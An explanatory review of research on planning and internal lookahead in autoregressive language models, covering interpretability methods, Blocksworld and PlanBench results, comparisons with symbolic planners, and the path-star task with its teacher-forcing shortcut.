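# Planning failures and internal lookahead in autoregressive language models

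## Planning, lookahead and the two kinds of evidence

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most models in wide use write in one direction, a small piece at a time, and cannot change a piece once they have written it. Researchers disagree about whether such a system can plan, and they draw on two kinds of evidence. Some give a model problems that require planning and check its answers. Others work in interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network, and look for signs of a later word in the network's activity before the model writes the words that lead up to it.

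Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" to test language models for planning. A natural ending is "an accountant", but the article comes first, and the choice between "a" and "an" depends on a noun the model has not yet written.

### From tokens to sentences

Models read and write tokens, which are whole words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. In one run of the network, called a forward pass, the model takes the text so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "is", for example, it gives some probability to "a", some to "an" and some to everything else. The software around the network picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Models that generate text this way are called autoregressive.

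Nearly all of them are transformers, networks that consist of a stack of similar layers. At each token position the network holds a long list of numbers, its activity at that position, and each layer adds something to the list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the update as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

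Here $h_\ell$ is the activity after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the activity after the attention part of the layer has added its output. Attention moves information between positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms information at a single position. In the accountant sentence, attention could bring "financial" and "records" to the position of "is", and an MLP could turn the combination into something that stands for the occupation. The number of layers is the same however hard the sentence is, which limits how many sequential steps the network can carry out before producing an article.

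Writing from left to right does not rule out planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, make this point with the chain rule of probability. For a prompt $p$ and a response $r_1, r_2, \dots$,

$$P(r_1, r_2, \dots \mid p) = \prod_i P(r_i \mid p, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

so a good enough next-token predictor can reproduce any distribution over texts at all. The accountant sentence shows what "good enough" involves. The correct probability of "an" after "is" equals the total probability of every continuation that begins with "an". A model that got this number exactly right would have to take the possible nouns into account before writing the article. Whether training produces such a model is another matter.

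The standard training method is teacher forcing. The network predicts each token of a real text from the correct tokens before it, regardless of its own earlier predictions. Training adjusts the network to raise the sum of $\log P(r_i \mid p, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$ over the true tokens. For the text "is an accountant", the network predicts what follows "is" and, separately, what follows "is an". If it assigns a higher probability to "a" than to "an" in the first prediction, training penalises the error, but the second prediction still uses the correct "an". The network is therefore never trained to continue a sentence after its own wrong article.

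A model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, which is called chain of thought. For example, it might write that the job is accountant and that the word begins with a vowel sound, then complete the sentence. Each written token goes back into the bottom layer on later forward passes, which gives the model more sequential steps and a place to store intermediate results. Latent planning happens in the network's activity alone, without written steps. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) explains that the difference matters for oversight because people can read and monitor a written reasoning trace but know much less about what a model can work out within one forward pass.

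### Four things that people call planning

In automated planning, to plan is to produce a valid plan. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gives the classical definition. A planning task is a tuple $\langle S, A, \gamma, s_0, G \rangle$, where $S$ is a set of states, $A$ is a set of actions, $\gamma$ is a function that gives the state each possible action leads to, $s_0$ is the initial state and $G$ is a set of goal states. A plan is executable if every action is possible in the state where it is taken, and valid if it also ends in a goal state.

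The accountant sentence fits this definition, if a little awkwardly. The states are stretches of text, an action adds a word, English grammar determines which words are possible, and the goal is a complete sentence that names a suitable job. "An accountant" and "a bookkeeper" are then both valid plans, while "a accountant" is not executable because the grammar doesn't allow it. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the practical advantages of formal problems: researchers can generate them from specifications, check the solutions automatically and vary the difficulty.

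A correct answer doesn't show how the model arrived at it. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, calls this behavioural underdetermination. Writing "an" before "accountant" is a good example. A model could write "an" because its internal activity already represents "accountant", or because "an" often followed similar phrases in its training text. It could also write "an" more or less by luck and then continue with a noun that fits.

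Interpretability researchers often use "planning" differently, to mean that the network represents a later step. If the activity at "is" already carries information about "accountant", the network has done some lookahead, meaning that it has computed something about a later step before producing an earlier one. Hanna and Ameisen object to calling this planning. Their counterexample is a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. An observer could probably predict many of the later numbers from the model's activity, but counting in twos takes no planning.

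They instead require both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, the network has a representation that causes it to produce a particular later token or concept. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the network to write earlier words that prepare for the later one. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", for example, a network might represent "Austin" as early as the word "Texas", and removing that representation might stop "Austin" from appearing. That would be forward planning only, because "is" would follow "Texas" whatever the capital was called. The accountant sentence is a useful test because its earlier word does depend on the later one.

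Other researchers define planning slightly differently. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) defines forward planning as just the creation of the early representation, and treats whether that representation brings about the later word as a separate question. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) contrasts planning with improvisation, in which a model picks each token as it comes and settles on a rhyme, for example, only when it reaches the end of the line. It counts a representation as planning only if suppressing it early on changes the next token, changes at least one token between that one and the planned word, and removes the planned word from the output. Taken literally, this definition excludes the accountant sentence, because there is no token between "an" and "accountant". Researchers using different definitions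 could therefore agree on everything that happens inside a network and still disagree about whether it plans.

Nothing so far has required the model to weigh one action against another, which is close to what people ordinarily mean by planning a route or a chess move. Sion describes deliberation as examining candidate outcomes, evaluating them and selecting an action by comparing them. To deliberate in this way over the accountant sentence, the network would have to represent that "a" leads towards "bookkeeper" and "an" towards "accountant", evaluate the two endings, and pick the article that leads to the better one. A representation of "accountant" can raise the probability of "an" without a second candidate or any evaluation.

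*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes a related distinction in psychology between goal-directed and habitual actions. An agent takes a goal-directed action because of the outcome it expects. A habitual action is a response to a cue that was present when the action earned a reward, regardless of the outcome's current value. An internal representation of "accountant" might work as such a cue. Although it represents a word the model has not yet produced, the network may have learned to follow it with "an" much as it learned to follow "salt and" with "pepper".

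### Reading a network's activity and changing it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activity. To look for the noun in sentences like the accountant one, they would collect many examples, record the activity $h$ at "is", and train the probe to predict the occupation. A linear probe computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $W$ and $b$ are learned during training and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. If the probe predicts the right occupation for sentences outside its training set, the activity contains enough information to identify it.

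The probe's success does not establish that the network computes the occupation or uses it. The sentence itself contains the words "handles financial records". If the activity at "is" only kept a trace of those words, the probe could learn to get from financial records to accountants even if the network had not. Alternatively, the network may compute the occupation without any later layer using it. A probe can also detect something correlated with the property, such as how common a word is, instead of the property itself.

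Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the problem to the disconnect between the probe and the original model. The probe's accuracy reflects how well the probe uses the information, not whether the model uses it. As a partial safeguard, Barez and colleagues describe training the same probe on random labels and subtracting that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels. A large gap makes it less likely that the probe has only memorised its examples, but does not show whether the model uses the information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervening in the network. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) turns this advice into an experimental design that separates the features a probe relies on from those the model's output is sensitive to, and then disables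 each group in turn. A probe that finds nothing is also hard to interpret because, as Sion points out, the failure applies only to that probe in the setting where researchers used it, and the information may still be present in another form or place.

Activation patching is one way to intervene. Researchers run the network on two prompts and replace some of the activity in one run with activity from the other. They might take the activity at the final "is" in "Someone who studies living organisms is", where the expected ending is "a biologist", and insert it at the same place in the accountant sentence. The effect is the difference between $M$ in the normal run and $M$ in the patched run, where $M$ could be the network's score for "an" minus its score for "a". If the preference moves towards "a", the activity at that position helps cause the choice of article. But the inserted activity may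 have contained an already computed preference for "a" as well as information about the occupation, and researchers need narrower patches to separate the two.

In steering, researchers add a chosen direction to the network's activity, $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. They often find $v$ by subtracting the average activity on one set of prompts from the average on a contrasting set. Adding a "bookkeeper" direction at "is" should change "an" to "a" if the network's choice of article depends on the planned noun. Successful steering shows that the direction can influence the output, but Barez and colleagues warn that it may do so through pathways that have little to do with the mechanism under study. Nainani and colleagues treat a case as undecided when steering produces nonsense. Removing a representation is a more direct test of whether the network used it in an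 ordinary run. If removal has no effect, the result is still ambiguous, because the network may hold the same information in several places.

All these methods need something to look for or to change, and single neurons make poor candidates because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Transcoder features are a substitute. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that learns to reproduce what one MLP does, by way of a large set of units of which only a few are active at a time:

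$$z = f(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(h) \approx W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is a feature. Researchers label it by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and checking which vocabulary items it promotes or suppresses. They can then draw a graph of how much each active feature raises the others and the final output. For the accountant sentence, the graph might contain a path from "financial records" through an "accountant" feature to "an". The graph describes a human-labeled approximation of the network, and the usual method of computing it holds the attention patterns fixed. A path is therefore a hypothesis, which researchers test by switching the features off or turning them up in the model itself.

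### How the two bodies of evidence seem to conflict

Many language models have failed tests that ask for a valid plan, and sceptics have argued that this is to be expected. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati and colleagues (2024) argue that a system which takes constant time to produce each token cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own. Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute the failures to training. They argue that teacher forcing can teach a model to exploit the correct answer tokens it sees instead of learning the lookahead a task requires, and they designed a small path-finding problem, the path-star task, to expose this. Interpretability researchers, however, report finding representations of later words that influence the words before them, and it is not obvious why a network would contain these if next-token training discourages lookahead.

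Some of the conflict arises because studies use "planning" to mean different things. A model that cannot solve a long formal problem may still represent "accountant" in time to write "an". The constant-time argument says that only a limited amount of computation fits in before each token, and choosing an article may need very little. Maar and colleagues similarly suggest that models could manage simple, heuristic planning, as people do when they speak, even if their general planning ability is poor. But different meanings don't explain all of the conflict. Xu and colleagues point to "seemingly contradictory conclusions" among studies of latent planning on graph problems. These studies disagree about what training can teach a network and how many steps ahead the network can then compute.

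Another question is whether a model ever selects an action by using a representation of its outcome. An "accountant" representation that raises the probability of "an" is partial evidence of this, since it represents a later word and affects an earlier one. It does not show that the network represents "accountant" as the result of writing "an", or that the model would have written "a" if that had led to a better ending.

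## What language models can and cannot do on classical planning problems

The accountant sentence only loosely fits the formal definition of a planning task. To test whether models can produce valid plans, researchers mostly use problems that fit the definition exactly. A popular one is Blocksworld, in which a hand that can hold one block at a time must rearrange blocks on a table. Suppose block C is on A, B is alone on the table, and the goal is a single stack with A on B and B on C.

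### Three blocks, six actions

In a classical planning problem, a state is a set of facts. The starting state here contains `on(C, A)`, `ontable(A)`, `ontable(B)`, `clear(C)`, `clear(B)` and `handempty`, where "clear" means that nothing sits on the block. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, define an action by its preconditions, the facts that must hold before the action is possible, and its effects, which add some facts and delete others. The function $\gamma$, which gives the state that each action leads to, then becomes set arithmetic:

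$$\gamma(s, a) = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a), \quad \text{provided that } \mathrm{pre}(a) \subseteq s$$

Researchers usually write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. A domain file describes the possible facts and actions, and a task file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. Blocksworld has four actions: picking a block up from the table, putting one down on it, unstacking one block from another, and stacking one on another. In PDDL, unstacking looks like this:

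```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y)
               (not (on ?x ?y)) (not (clear ?x)) (not (handempty))))
```

The symbols `?x` and `?y` stand for any two blocks, so the same domain file works for three blocks or 300. Six actions solve the example:

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C in the hand, A and B on the table |
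| 2 | Put down C | All three blocks on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | B in the hand, A and C on the table |
| 4 | Stack B on C | B on C, A on the table |
| 5 | Pick up A | A in the hand, B on C |
| 6 | Stack A on B | A on B on C |

The goal has two parts, and the hand cannot finish either one first without having to undo it later. If it starts with "A on B", it moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then has to take A off again to move B onto C. If it starts with "B on C", it can put B on C in two actions, but C is still on A, so A ends up at the bottom of the stack. Planning researchers call this problem the Sussman anomaly.

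The critical choice comes after step 2, when all three blocks are on the table. Picking up either A or B leads quickly to part of the goal, but only picking up B avoids undoing work later. A planner that looked ahead from each choice would discover this, though a planner could also choose B without looking ahead.

### Early failures and the retrieval claim

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues built PlanBench, a fully automated test of planning. A generator creates problems, templates turn the PDDL into English, the model writes a plan, and a parser turns the plan back into PDDL for a validator to check. The prompt states all the rules. The Blocksworld part has 600 problems with three to five blocks. After seeing one worked example, OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 34.3% of them, and the older InstructGPT-3 solved 6.8%. GPT-4 also had trouble predicting the results of actions. When given the actions and asked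 only for the resulting state, it was right 31.8% of the time.

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave 50 people one Blocksworld problem each, and 39 of them wrote a valid plan. The researchers also tested GPT-4 on 600 Blocksworld problems and on obfuscated versions that kept the rules but changed the names. One version, Mystery Blocksworld, uses misleading words, so "pickup" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast" and "handempty" becomes "harmony". Another uses random strings. These changes make no difference to a symbolic planner, a program that searches through the states that a PDDL file defines. But GPT-4, without a worked example, solved 210 of the 600 problems with the ordinary names, one with the misleading words and none with the random strings.

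To see how the plans went wrong, the researchers marked them again under easier rules. In one version, actions no longer made any fact false. The failed approach to the three-block problem would then pass, because B still counts as clear after A is placed on it and the hand can pick B up. In another version, the researchers ignored preconditions, so any action was possible at any time. Even with both changes combined, about 39% of GPT-4's plans did not reach the goal, so conflicts between parts of the goal cannot have been the only problem.

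*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* interprets the drop in performance under obfuscation as a sign that models retrieve plans approximately instead of constructing them. The paper distinguishes general knowledge about a kind of task, such as knowing that you have to clear a block before you can move it, from the ability to assemble actions so that none interferes with another. People easily confuse the two. A model with only the knowledge can write a convincing wedding plan, because nobody checks whether every step is possible.

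GPT-4's results fit this claim well but do not prove it. The people in the 2023 study saw the ordinary names, and they would probably also have done worse with "feast" and "harmony". A solver might also use the meaning of "unstack" to keep track of the blocks, which is more than retrieving a plan. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), a later paper by the same group, provides stronger evidence. GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the problems when the prompt included the translation from Mystery Blocksworld back to ordinary Blocksworld, although language models are usually good at translating.

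Training did not help much at first. In the 2023 study, GPT-3 solved about 20% of the test set after being fine-tuned on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with their solutions. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) argues that this kind of fine-tuning only converts planning into retrieval from memory, so even a high score would not have shown that the model could plan. If so, only success on problems that differ from the training examples in some important way, such as their names, size or rules, can count as evidence against the retrieval claim.

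Kambhampati and colleagues recommended having models propose plans and other software check them. In their LLM-Modulo framework, an external verifier finds the faults in a candidate plan and returns them to the model, which then proposes another. The 2023 study tried this with GPT-4 on 50 problems from each domain that the model had previously failed. Within 15 rounds of feedback, GPT-4 solved 41 in Blocksworld, 35 in Logistics (a domain about moving packages by truck and plane) and five in Mystery Blocksworld. A planner that repairs faulty plans needed 8.9 search steps on average when it started from GPT-4's plan, compared with 15.8 from an empty plan and 20.1 from a random one. This advantage disappeared in Mystery Blocksworld.

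The verifier had to be separate software because the models were bad at checking their own answers. In a graph-colouring experiment that Kambhampati and colleagues describe, letting GPT-4 criticise its own answers made the results worse. It failed to recognise some correct answers and replaced them with wrong ones.

### The first reasoning models

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which writes a long private chain of thought before it answers. Because it can spend more tokens on a harder problem, the argument about constant time per token applies to it differently. Valmeekam and colleagues ran it on the PlanBench problems within a week. Of the earlier models they had tested, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did best on the ordinary Blocksworld problems, solving 62.6%, and none reached 5% on the Mystery version. o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the Mystery ones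 and 37.3% of those with random strings.

o1-preview solved 23.6% of 110 larger problems with ordinary names, which had 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps. Most of the problems it solved needed fewer than 28 steps. On 100 small problems changed to make the goal impossible, it correctly called 27 unsolvable and wrote a full plan for 54. It also made the opposite error on the obfuscated problems with random strings, declaring 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible.

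*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) accordingly describes o1 as an "approximate reasoner", whereas the group had described earlier models as approximate retrievers. It still recommends pairing o1 with a verifier. o1-preview was also expensive, at about $42 per 100 problems compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a standard symbolic planner, solved all the problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

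### Larger problems and newer models

PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested models on much harder problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), and the latest version of the paper includes models from 2026. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, 360 in all. The Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, and some plans have more than 1,000 steps.

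The models received the PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a short checklist. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and a validator checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers ran the symbolic planners LAMA, a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, the winners of two tracks of the 2023 competition. Each planner had a limit of 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. The obfuscated versions of the problems replaced every name with a random string.

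| System | Solved, standard names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, more than any of the planners. Newer models have come out since, and the best of them can probably solve at least that many. The claim that language models cannot produce valid plans by themselves is no longer true of the strongest models, at least on problems like these.

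Results differ widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu by 44 to 23 in Childsnack, which involves making and serving sandwiches, and by 45 to 30 in Spanner, where a worker collects spanners on the way to a gate and tightens nuts there. It lost by 36 to 45 in Miconic, an elevator domain, and by 16 to 31 in Rovers, where several vehicles share the work of exploring a planet. Corrêa and colleagues note that the models do especially well where the same pattern of actions repeats. The planners also have different strengths, and picking the best of the three for each domain would solve 253 problems.

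Obfuscation still lowers scores, but much less than it used to. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer problems, a drop of about 6%, while GPT-5's total fell by a quarter and DeepSeek-R1's by two fifths. Gemini may lose less because it recognises the domain behind the random strings. Corrêa and colleagues found, from the reasoning Google shows to users, that Gemini consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile (a floor-painting domain), Sokoban and Transport from their structure. For example, it might identify Sokoban from a grid with boxes to push. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

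With random names in place of the standard ones, Gemini solved seven fewer problems in the four domains it failed to recognise (134, down from 141) and seven fewer in the four it recognised (97, down from 104). If recognition explained the high score, the drop should have been much larger in the domains it failed to recognise. Recognition cannot explain the 134 problems solved there, though it may have helped with some of the other 97.

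The model also used many more reasoning tokens on the obfuscated problems, which lack familiar names, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. In general, the models need far more computing power than the planners, which run on a single processor core and typically finish within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run. The comparison therefore shows which systems can find more plans under these limits, but it doesn't measure how efficiently they plan.

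### A less favourable study from the same year

By contrast, *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) reports no clear evidence that models keep track of the state as they write. The October 2026 version covers eight models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT 6 Sol. Among the invalid plans, 58.3% break a rule with their first action, as a plan for the three-block problem would if it began by picking up A. The average plan contains 3.55 executable actions, while the shortest valid plans average 9.47 actions.

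Their problems are mostly much smaller than those of Corrêa and colleagues, so difficulty cannot explain the disagreement. The choice of models explains some of it. Half of the eight are open models with at most 26 billion parameters, which produced valid plans between 5% and 11% of the time. The commercial models did far better, but their scores depended heavily on the prompt. These are the percentages of valid plans from Gemini 3.1 Pro:

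| Prompt | Blocksworld, three blocks | Blocksworld, more blocks | Elevator | Logistics | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDL, one example | 28 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| English, one example with each state written out | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 25 |
| English, one example | 34 | 0 | 99 | 0 | 15 |
| English, no example | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Corrêa and colleagues used PDDL prompts, and the two studies' results for Gemini mostly agree when the prompts are in PDDL. The exception is that Gemini, oddly, did worse with three blocks than with more. Gemini also solved every Blocksworld problem when the English example spelled out each state, so English by itself does not seem to be the obstacle.

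Of 16,000 expected plans, Armony and colleagues discarded 5,479 because the model produced nothing, ran out of time or wrote something that their parser could not turn into a plan. Counting these as failures would lower the scores, so the discarded outputs could explain the poor results only if many of them contained valid plans in an unexpected format. Discarding them does make the averages less reliable, because some combinations of model and prompt appear to have very few plans left.

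The remaining plans may have a bigger problem, which is that they were scored incorrectly. When given one English example, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro have identical values on all twelve measures for the larger Blocksworld problems, including an average of 12.85 edits to turn a plan into the reference plan. Models from three companies are unlikely to make the same mistakes on 100 problems. They may all have written nearly the same plans, perhaps correct ones, that the software then misread or checked against the wrong problems.

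The Logistics result is also suspicious because OpenAI's small o4-mini model wrote valid plans for 91% of the three-block and Logistics problems combined in the paper's 2025 results. It would be hard to reach that figure without solving most of the Logistics problems, yet the newer and larger GPT 6 Sol solved only about a quarter of them in the 2026 run. A change in how the software handled the English answers seems more likely than such a loss of ability.

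Gemini's odd result with three blocks follows a different pattern. With one English example, every action it wrote was possible and matched the reference plan, but only 34% of the plans reached the goal. We would expect this if the answers had been cut short. The researchers did limit the open models to 4,096 tokens of reasoning and 1,024 for the answer when the example spelled out each state. In the study by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used 16 times that many reasoning tokens.

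Armony and colleagues treat these results as genuine, and nothing in the paper proves that they are errors. But if they are errors, they could affect the main finding considerably. On the larger Blocksworld problems and Logistics, each of the three big models has five combinations of domain and English prompt in which almost every plan fails at the first action. These combinations account for up to 1,500 of the study's about 4,100 first-action failures.

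Some of the criticism still holds. Even with PDDL prompts, Claude Opus 4.8 solved only 50% of the Logistics problems and 65% of the Elevator problems, all of which a symbolic planner can solve. In the Satellite domain, GPT 6 Sol solved 100% of the problems with PDDL but only 34% with one English example, although nearly all the actions in its English plans were possible. A model that does well in one format may therefore do poorly in another. But a model that solves 100 out of 100 Blocksworld problems must keep track of the blocks somehow, whether in its internal activity or in its written reasoning.

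### What a plan reveals about how a model found it

A model could write the six actions for the three-block problem from memory, because the problem appears in textbooks. It could also compare the options after step 2 and reject picking up A because of what would follow. A simpler method is to put every block on the table, then build the goal stack from the bottom up. This procedure solves any solvable Blocksworld problem that asks for a particular arrangement of blocks. In this example it produces the same six actions, and the model doesn't have to detect that the two parts of the goal conflict.

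Models that produce valid plans for new problems with hundreds of blocks and random names are probably following the simple procedure, not relying on memory alone. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's reasoning and found that it often unstacked everything and started again from the table. Following this procedure for hundreds of steps requires tracking the state accurately, which GPT-4 was bad at, but it doesn't require comparing possible futures. Spanner is similar, because a worker who picks up every spanner along the way will have enough at the gate.

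Harder requirements can rule out some of these simple procedures. Putting every block on the table often wastes moves, so a test could ask for the shortest plan, as researchers at Google DeepMind have done. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan. In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a bad push can make the goal unreachable. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems, compared with 22 for Scorpion Maidu. Gemini's lower score may reflect a weakness in looking ahead, but Gemini also did poorly in Rovers, so the Sokoban result does not identify the cause.

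Another way to test planning is to change the rules. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) added one sentence to familiar problems. In one problem, a red block sits on a blue block, a yellow block stands beside them, and the task is to reverse red and blue. This normally takes four actions, but the added sentence requires the solver to move yellow immediately after moving red, which raises the total to six. Such constraints roughly halved the performance of four reasoning models. We would expect this drop if the models relied on procedures learned for the standard rules, but a constraint can also make a problem harder for a solver that does search. The study also covers only models available in 2025.

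Asking separate questions about parts of a planning task gives more detail than a single score. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), Huang and colleagues used 1,040 questions of eight kinds. Some ask which actions are possible in a state or what an action would change. Others ask whether a situation is reachable, or which facts must become true at some point in every valid plan. These facts are called landmarks, and "A is clear" is one in the three-block problem.

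The researchers compared statistical models of the pattern of right and wrong answers. The best balance of fit and simplicity came from a model with two abilities:

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_{i1} - b_{j1}) \cdot \sigma(\theta_{i2} - b_{j2})$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that language model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly, $\theta$ is the model's two abilities, $b$ is the question's difficulty on each, and $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. The first ability mostly concerns single actions and their effects, and it improved with larger models and with written reasoning. The second concerns reachability and landmarks, and it hardly improved. The study covers only open models of up to 27 billion parameters, so the strongest models may not have the same weakness. If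 they do, they could still score high in Blocksworld, since the put-everything-down procedure needs only the first ability.

Wrong answers are also hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues asked the same models whether candidate answers were valid, and trained linear probes to predict validity from the models' internal activity. The probes were right 66% of the time on average, compared with 50% for the models' own judgements. The models may therefore contain information about validity that they don't use when they answer, although the probes' success alone cannot establish this.

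## How next-token training can teach a shortcut instead of planning

Blocksworld scores measure what a finished model can do, but we can infer little from them about what its training could have taught it. Bachmann and Nagarajan studied the training itself, using a problem far simpler than Blocksworld in which the solver makes only one real choice. They found that models trained in the standard way did no better than chance. Their explanation begins with an older dispute about whether predicting one token at a time is compatible with planning.

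### Errors that accumulate

The chain rule of probability implies that a perfect next-token predictor could reproduce even texts whose authors planned every sentence. Defenders of next-token prediction can use this argument, but real predictors make mistakes.

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, argued that these mistakes doom autoregressive models. Suppose each token has a probability $\epsilon$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $L$ tokens is then correct with probability $(1-\epsilon)^L$, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". Bachmann and Nagarajan give an example with an error rate of 1% and 200 tokens:

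$$(1 - 0.01)^{200} \approx 0.134$$

The model gets each token right 99% of the time, but it has about an 87% chance of making at least one mistake.

The calculation assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) questions independence in particular, because a transformer can attend to everything it has already written. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with integers, named one word per turn and asked for the running total, so the task needed no planning. The error rate rose as the task went on, and rose further when the researchers planted mistakes in earlier turns, so the formula was too optimistic for these models. But earlier mistakes had little effect on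 models that reasoned in writing before they answered, and GPT-5 completed over 2,100 steps in a single turn.

The theoretical results are mixed too. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves that a learner imitating a deterministic expert, using the same logarithmic loss as a language model, has a guarantee that does not weaken as the sequence gets longer. For learners that cannot match the expert exactly, Rohatgi and Block (2025) prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that the guarantee from any objective resembling next-token prediction weakens at least in proportion to the length.

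Bachmann and Nagarajan raise a different objection, arguing that on some tasks training doesn't produce an accurate next-token predictor. The compounding argument assumes that it does. A model that errs on 1% of tokens has already learned what to do and only makes mistakes in carrying it out, so software could check its output, return to the last correct token and let it try again.

### A graph with three arms

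Their test problem is the path-star task. A path-star graph has a central node with several arms of equal length, and the task is to write the path from the centre to a given node at the end of one arm. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example with three arms:

```
4 → 9 → 1  → 3
4 → 8 → 2  → 7
4 → 5 → 10 → 6
```

The model doesn't receive this drawing. Its prompt lists the nine edges in random order, followed by the start and the goal:

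```
2→7, 4→5, 1→3, 10→6, 4→9, 8→2, 5→10, 4→8, 9→1
from 4 to 7
```

The correct answer is 4, 8, 2, 7. A graph with $d$ arms of $l$ nodes, counting the centre as part of each arm, has $1 + d(l-1)$ nodes. The node numbers are random labels that change from graph to graph, so a model cannot simply learn that 8 leads to 7.

Working backwards from 7 is easier than following each arm outwards until one of them ends there. Only one edge leads into 7, and it comes from 2. Only one leads into 2, and it comes from 8, which is next to the start. None of these steps involves a choice, but the model has to write the path from the start, so the task requires little besides the lookahead needed to get from 7 back to 8 before writing anything after the 4.

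### The Clever Hans cheat

Under teacher forcing, the model predicts each token of the answer with the correct earlier tokens in view. For the example, its predictions are:

| Answer so far | Correct next token | Where the model can find it |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 4 | The start node in the prompt |
| 4 | 8 | One of three edges: 4→9, 4→8, 4→5 |
| 4, 8 | 2 | The only edge out of 8: 8→2 |
| 4, 8, 2 | 7 | The only edge out of 2: 2→7 |

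Only the 8 requires any planning. For the 2 and the 7, the model can take the last revealed node, find the edge that starts there and copy its other end. A model that has learned this lookup, and has no idea which arm leads to the goal, gives the 8 a probability of one third and the other tokens a probability of one. Its total loss is

$$-\ln 1 - \ln \tfrac{1}{3} - \ln 1 - \ln 1 = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$$

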